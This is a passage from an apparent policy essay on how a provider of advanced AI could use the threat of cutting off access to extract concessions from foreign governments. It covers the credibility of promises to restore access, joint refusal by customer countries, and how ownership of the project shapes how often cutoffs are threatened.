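The target would have less time to build a substitute. Suppose it needs two years to match the system it lost, and the length of task the provider's AGI can handle keeps doubling every four months. By the time the target finishes, the provider's system would handle tasks 64 times as long as the target's could. The target could still do its own office work, but it would be badly behind in a war or a race to invent things.

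These changes strengthen the threat to cut off access but make the promise to restore it less credible. A target that gives up a military base today has no assurance that the provider won't demand a port next year, and it may be less able to refuse after the first concession. Some governments would therefore resist the first demand, or limit their use of AGI before any demand came. Others might judge that they couldn't do without it. A provider that wanted a series of concessions would do better to keep each one small and visibly honor every agreement.

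Foreign customers could also agree to refuse together. This would raise the provider's costs if it needed what they jointly supplied. But the provider could offer better access to the first country that left the agreement, and each country would have reason to fear that another would accept first. Britain sought an exemption for itself in June 2026, when the lost models were only days old and good substitutes remained.

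Who owned the AGI would affect how often cutoffs were threatened. A private company would have its own reasons to keep selling, so its government would have to overrule it to impose a cutoff. A government that ran the project itself would not face that resistance. A joint project between countries could protect its members if each could veto a cutoff against itself, but countries outside it would face all the members acting as one supplier.
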